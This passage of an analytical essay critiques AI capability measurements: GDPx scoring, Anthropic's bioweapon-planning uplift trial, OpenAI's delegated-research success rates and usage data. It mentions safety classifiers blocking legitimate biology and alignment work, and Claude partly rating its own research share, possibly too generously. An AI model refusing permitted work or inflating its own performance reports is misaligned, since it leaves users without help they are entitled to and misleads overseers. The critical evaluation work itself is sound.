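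All-or-nothing scoring probably explains some of the zeros, as it did many of the failures on Harvey's legal benchmark. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) use partial credit in a second ranking to get more information from the finance and legal tasks. If Mercor had used all-or-nothing scoring for its closes, the model would still have averaged 100%, but the accountants would have averaged 0%, because the best of them reached only about 90%.

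Models sometimes score zero on GDPx's tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended) because safety classifiers, filters that developers add to block certain requests, stop them from attempting the work. A zero is the right score for a customer who needs the work done, since a refusal is no use to a biologist with a legitimate project. But it doesn't measure how much the model could do if someone removed the filter, which is the main concern when experts assess whether a model is dangerous.

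The record didn't last long. Kan and colleagues report that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra's score was double GPT-6 Astra's at launch. However, the newer model also has weaker filters and refuses some tasks by itself, so ability may not account for the whole rise.

Mercor and SemiAnalysis both benefit from results like these. Mercor recruits experts, and it argues in its article that new benchmark tasks may need many experts working together for tens of hours. SemiAnalysis gains attention from a test that separates the newest models when older tests can't, and its partners can advertise that they write tasks the best models fail. These interests affect which tasks get built and which number goes in the headline, though they don't make either result false. A simple check would be to have experienced people in each of the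 11 fields attempt a sample of that field's tasks. The best model's 12% at launch would be above their average if they scored 5%, but far below it if they scored 80%.

### Written plans as evidence of danger

With most professional work, someone can eventually use it and see whether it was any good. Researchers who study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon can't do that. One substitute is to have people write plans, some with AI and some without, and have experts score them.

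Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Opus 4 and described it in the model's May 2025 system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the other groups could also use a Claude model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

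The internet group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic expresses the difference as a ratio, which it calls *uplift*:

uplift = score with AI / score without AI = 63 / 25 ≈ 2.5

Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed a stricter level of safeguards, and released the model with them as a precaution. This claim is more modest than saying that the model enables people to make weapons, but it is more useful for a release decision, because unnecessary safeguards inconvenience some legitimate users, while missing ones could contribute to many deaths. Opus 4 is long out of date, but the method shows that a major release decision can depend on a rubric.

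The ratio is sensitive to the lower score. The system card gives a margin of 13 percentage points either way for the internet group. If that group's true average were 38%, the uplift would be 1.7, and if it were 12%, the uplift would be more than 5. When the internet group scores 25%, even perfect plans can't show an uplift above 4, however much the AI would help in practice. A harder rubric would lower both groups' scores and could produce a higher ratio from the same plans.

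Polished writing could make the model look more dangerous than it is. An AI-assisted plan is likely to be longer and better organized, and to mention more of the steps on a grader's list. If a rubric gives credit for mentioning a step, a participant can earn most of the points by pasting in text they don't understand. Lawyers and automated judges both tended to prefer longer answers, and there is no reason to think biosecurity experts are different. If presentation alone added ten points to the AI group's average, the true uplift would be 53/25, or 2.1. A plan would also fail if any essential step were wrong, so one that scores 90% may be no closer to working than one that scores 50%. Anthropic noted in its report on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that even the highest-scoring plan contained critical mistakes.

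A rubric can also miss competence and make the model look safer than it is. Skilled people leave out what they consider obvious, as the doctors in ClinConsensus probably did when their answers met only a third of the criteria. A participant might get no points for a workable approach that the rubric's author hadn't thought of. An AI might also help most after the plan is written, when something goes wrong and the person asks what to do next. The plan can't show that help, so a trial could find little difference between the groups' plans even if the model would greatly help someone carrying them out.

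Evaluators can reduce both errors. Someone outside the trial could rewrite all the plans in the same format and at similar length before the experts see them, to limit the effect of polish. The experts could then record fatal mistakes separately from the total score and name the plans that worry them most, since a worrying plan with a low score would suggest that the rubric is missing something.

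The better check is whether people with AI do better at harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. With so few successes in either group, the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. It also tested models that developers have since replaced. Still, a large gap between two groups' written plans need not lead to a similar gap in what they can do in the laboratory.

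### The tasks researchers chose to delegate

AI companies also grade the work that agents do for their own staff. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that, of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents had completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

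These were real assignments from OpenAI's researchers, which is an advantage over a benchmark, but nobody wrote a rubric or answer key for them beforehand. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report that preceded this one, describes how an AI classifier examined the sessions and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine and left out cases where the classifier was uncertain. It updated the method for November, so some of these details may have changed.

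Leaving out uncertain cases is reasonable, but it can change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 tasks and the classifier can tell whether 600 of them succeeded, and 276 (46%) did. The true rate for all 1,000 is about 36% if 20% of the other 400 succeeded, and about 56% if 70% did. Tasks that leave a clear result, such as a program that runs, are easier to classify than a request to suggest the next experiment. The classifier will therefore tend to count work where correctness matters most and leave out work that depends on judgement.

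Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they learn from experience. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. To see how much the choice of tasks could matter, imagine a team that delegates only these two kinds. If all its tasks are serving code, the success rate is 25%. If monitoring grows to 39% of its tasks, the rate becomes

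0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% ≈ 46%

The overall rate would nearly double without the agents getting better at anything. This probably isn't what happened at OpenAI, because its models improved a lot between March and October, and researchers may have started to delegate harder tasks as they came to trust them. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in capability. It could isolate them by giving the newest agents a random sample of March's assignments and having researchers grade the results without knowing which model did the work.

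It is easy to leave out the word "delegated" when reporting this finding. The full headline of The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) omits it and refers to tasks that "take researchers 2 to 4 hours", though the article explains the restriction. Without the word, agents seem to finish nearly half of a researcher's ordinary assignments. The finding excludes tasks that researchers kept for themselves, perhaps because they expected an agent to fail.

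In September, OpenAI made its broadest claim, announcing that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no required success rate. In the same report, OpenAI says that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. That fits "under human direction", but a manager who hired an intern might expect to intervene less.

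Another company, Anthropic, defines AI's share of research differently, so its figure can't settle how much research AI does. Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, and Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. An outside panel could re-rate a sample to check whether Claude rates itself too generously.

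Researchers who had used OpenAI's agents complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", careless or empty output. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. These opinions are compatible because an agent that fails at half its tasks can still be very useful if researchers can quickly identify and discard the failures. It is much less useful when the failures look like successes, as they did in the reports from Epoch's InnovationEval.

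*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the shadow evaluations, in which researchers graded AI attempts at their own questions. It argues that most tests of research agents cover narrow tasks with easily verified results. OpenAI's 46% figure has a similar limit because its method depends on finding a clear outcome. The figure is good evidence that agents can do many pieces of a research project, but weak evidence that they could choose the project or recognise when it had failed.

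### More use after better scores

Another way to test a capability claim is to see whether people use the system more after its scores improve. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a December report by company economists Mokski and Sarkar, applies this test to business customers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. The most capable models' share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold.

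Mokski and Sarkar then looked at 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales. For each, they compared how much GPT-5.6 had improved on the related GDPval tasks with how fast the most capable models' share of use had grown. That share tended to grow faster in departments with larger GDPval gains, with a correlation of 0.34.

Squaring the correlation shows that GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments. Although the usage figures may come from a great many people, the correlation rests on only 19 data points, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.69. That range is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. Mokski and Sarkar write that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage" but leave out other influences, and the data can't support a much stronger claim.

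Use is also an uncertain sign of adequacy. If a sales manager gets a shallow market analysis and sends three more requests to fix it, the log contains four requests instead of the one that an adequate answer would have needed. Some departments may have switched models because their employer changed the default or a colleague recommended the new one. OpenAI earns money from use and created GDPval, so it has an interest in finding a link between use and GDPval results, though it described a weak result as weak.

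Customers who keep paying for a model presumably get something from it, and that is evidence no rubric can provide. This evidence would be stronger if OpenAI also recorded what users did with the answers. A sample of users could report whether they sent a document on as it was, spent an hour repairing it or threw it away. If departments with larger GDPval gains also had more documents that users sent on unchanged, that would be some evidence that the benchmark measures adequacy, at least as the people doing the work judge it.
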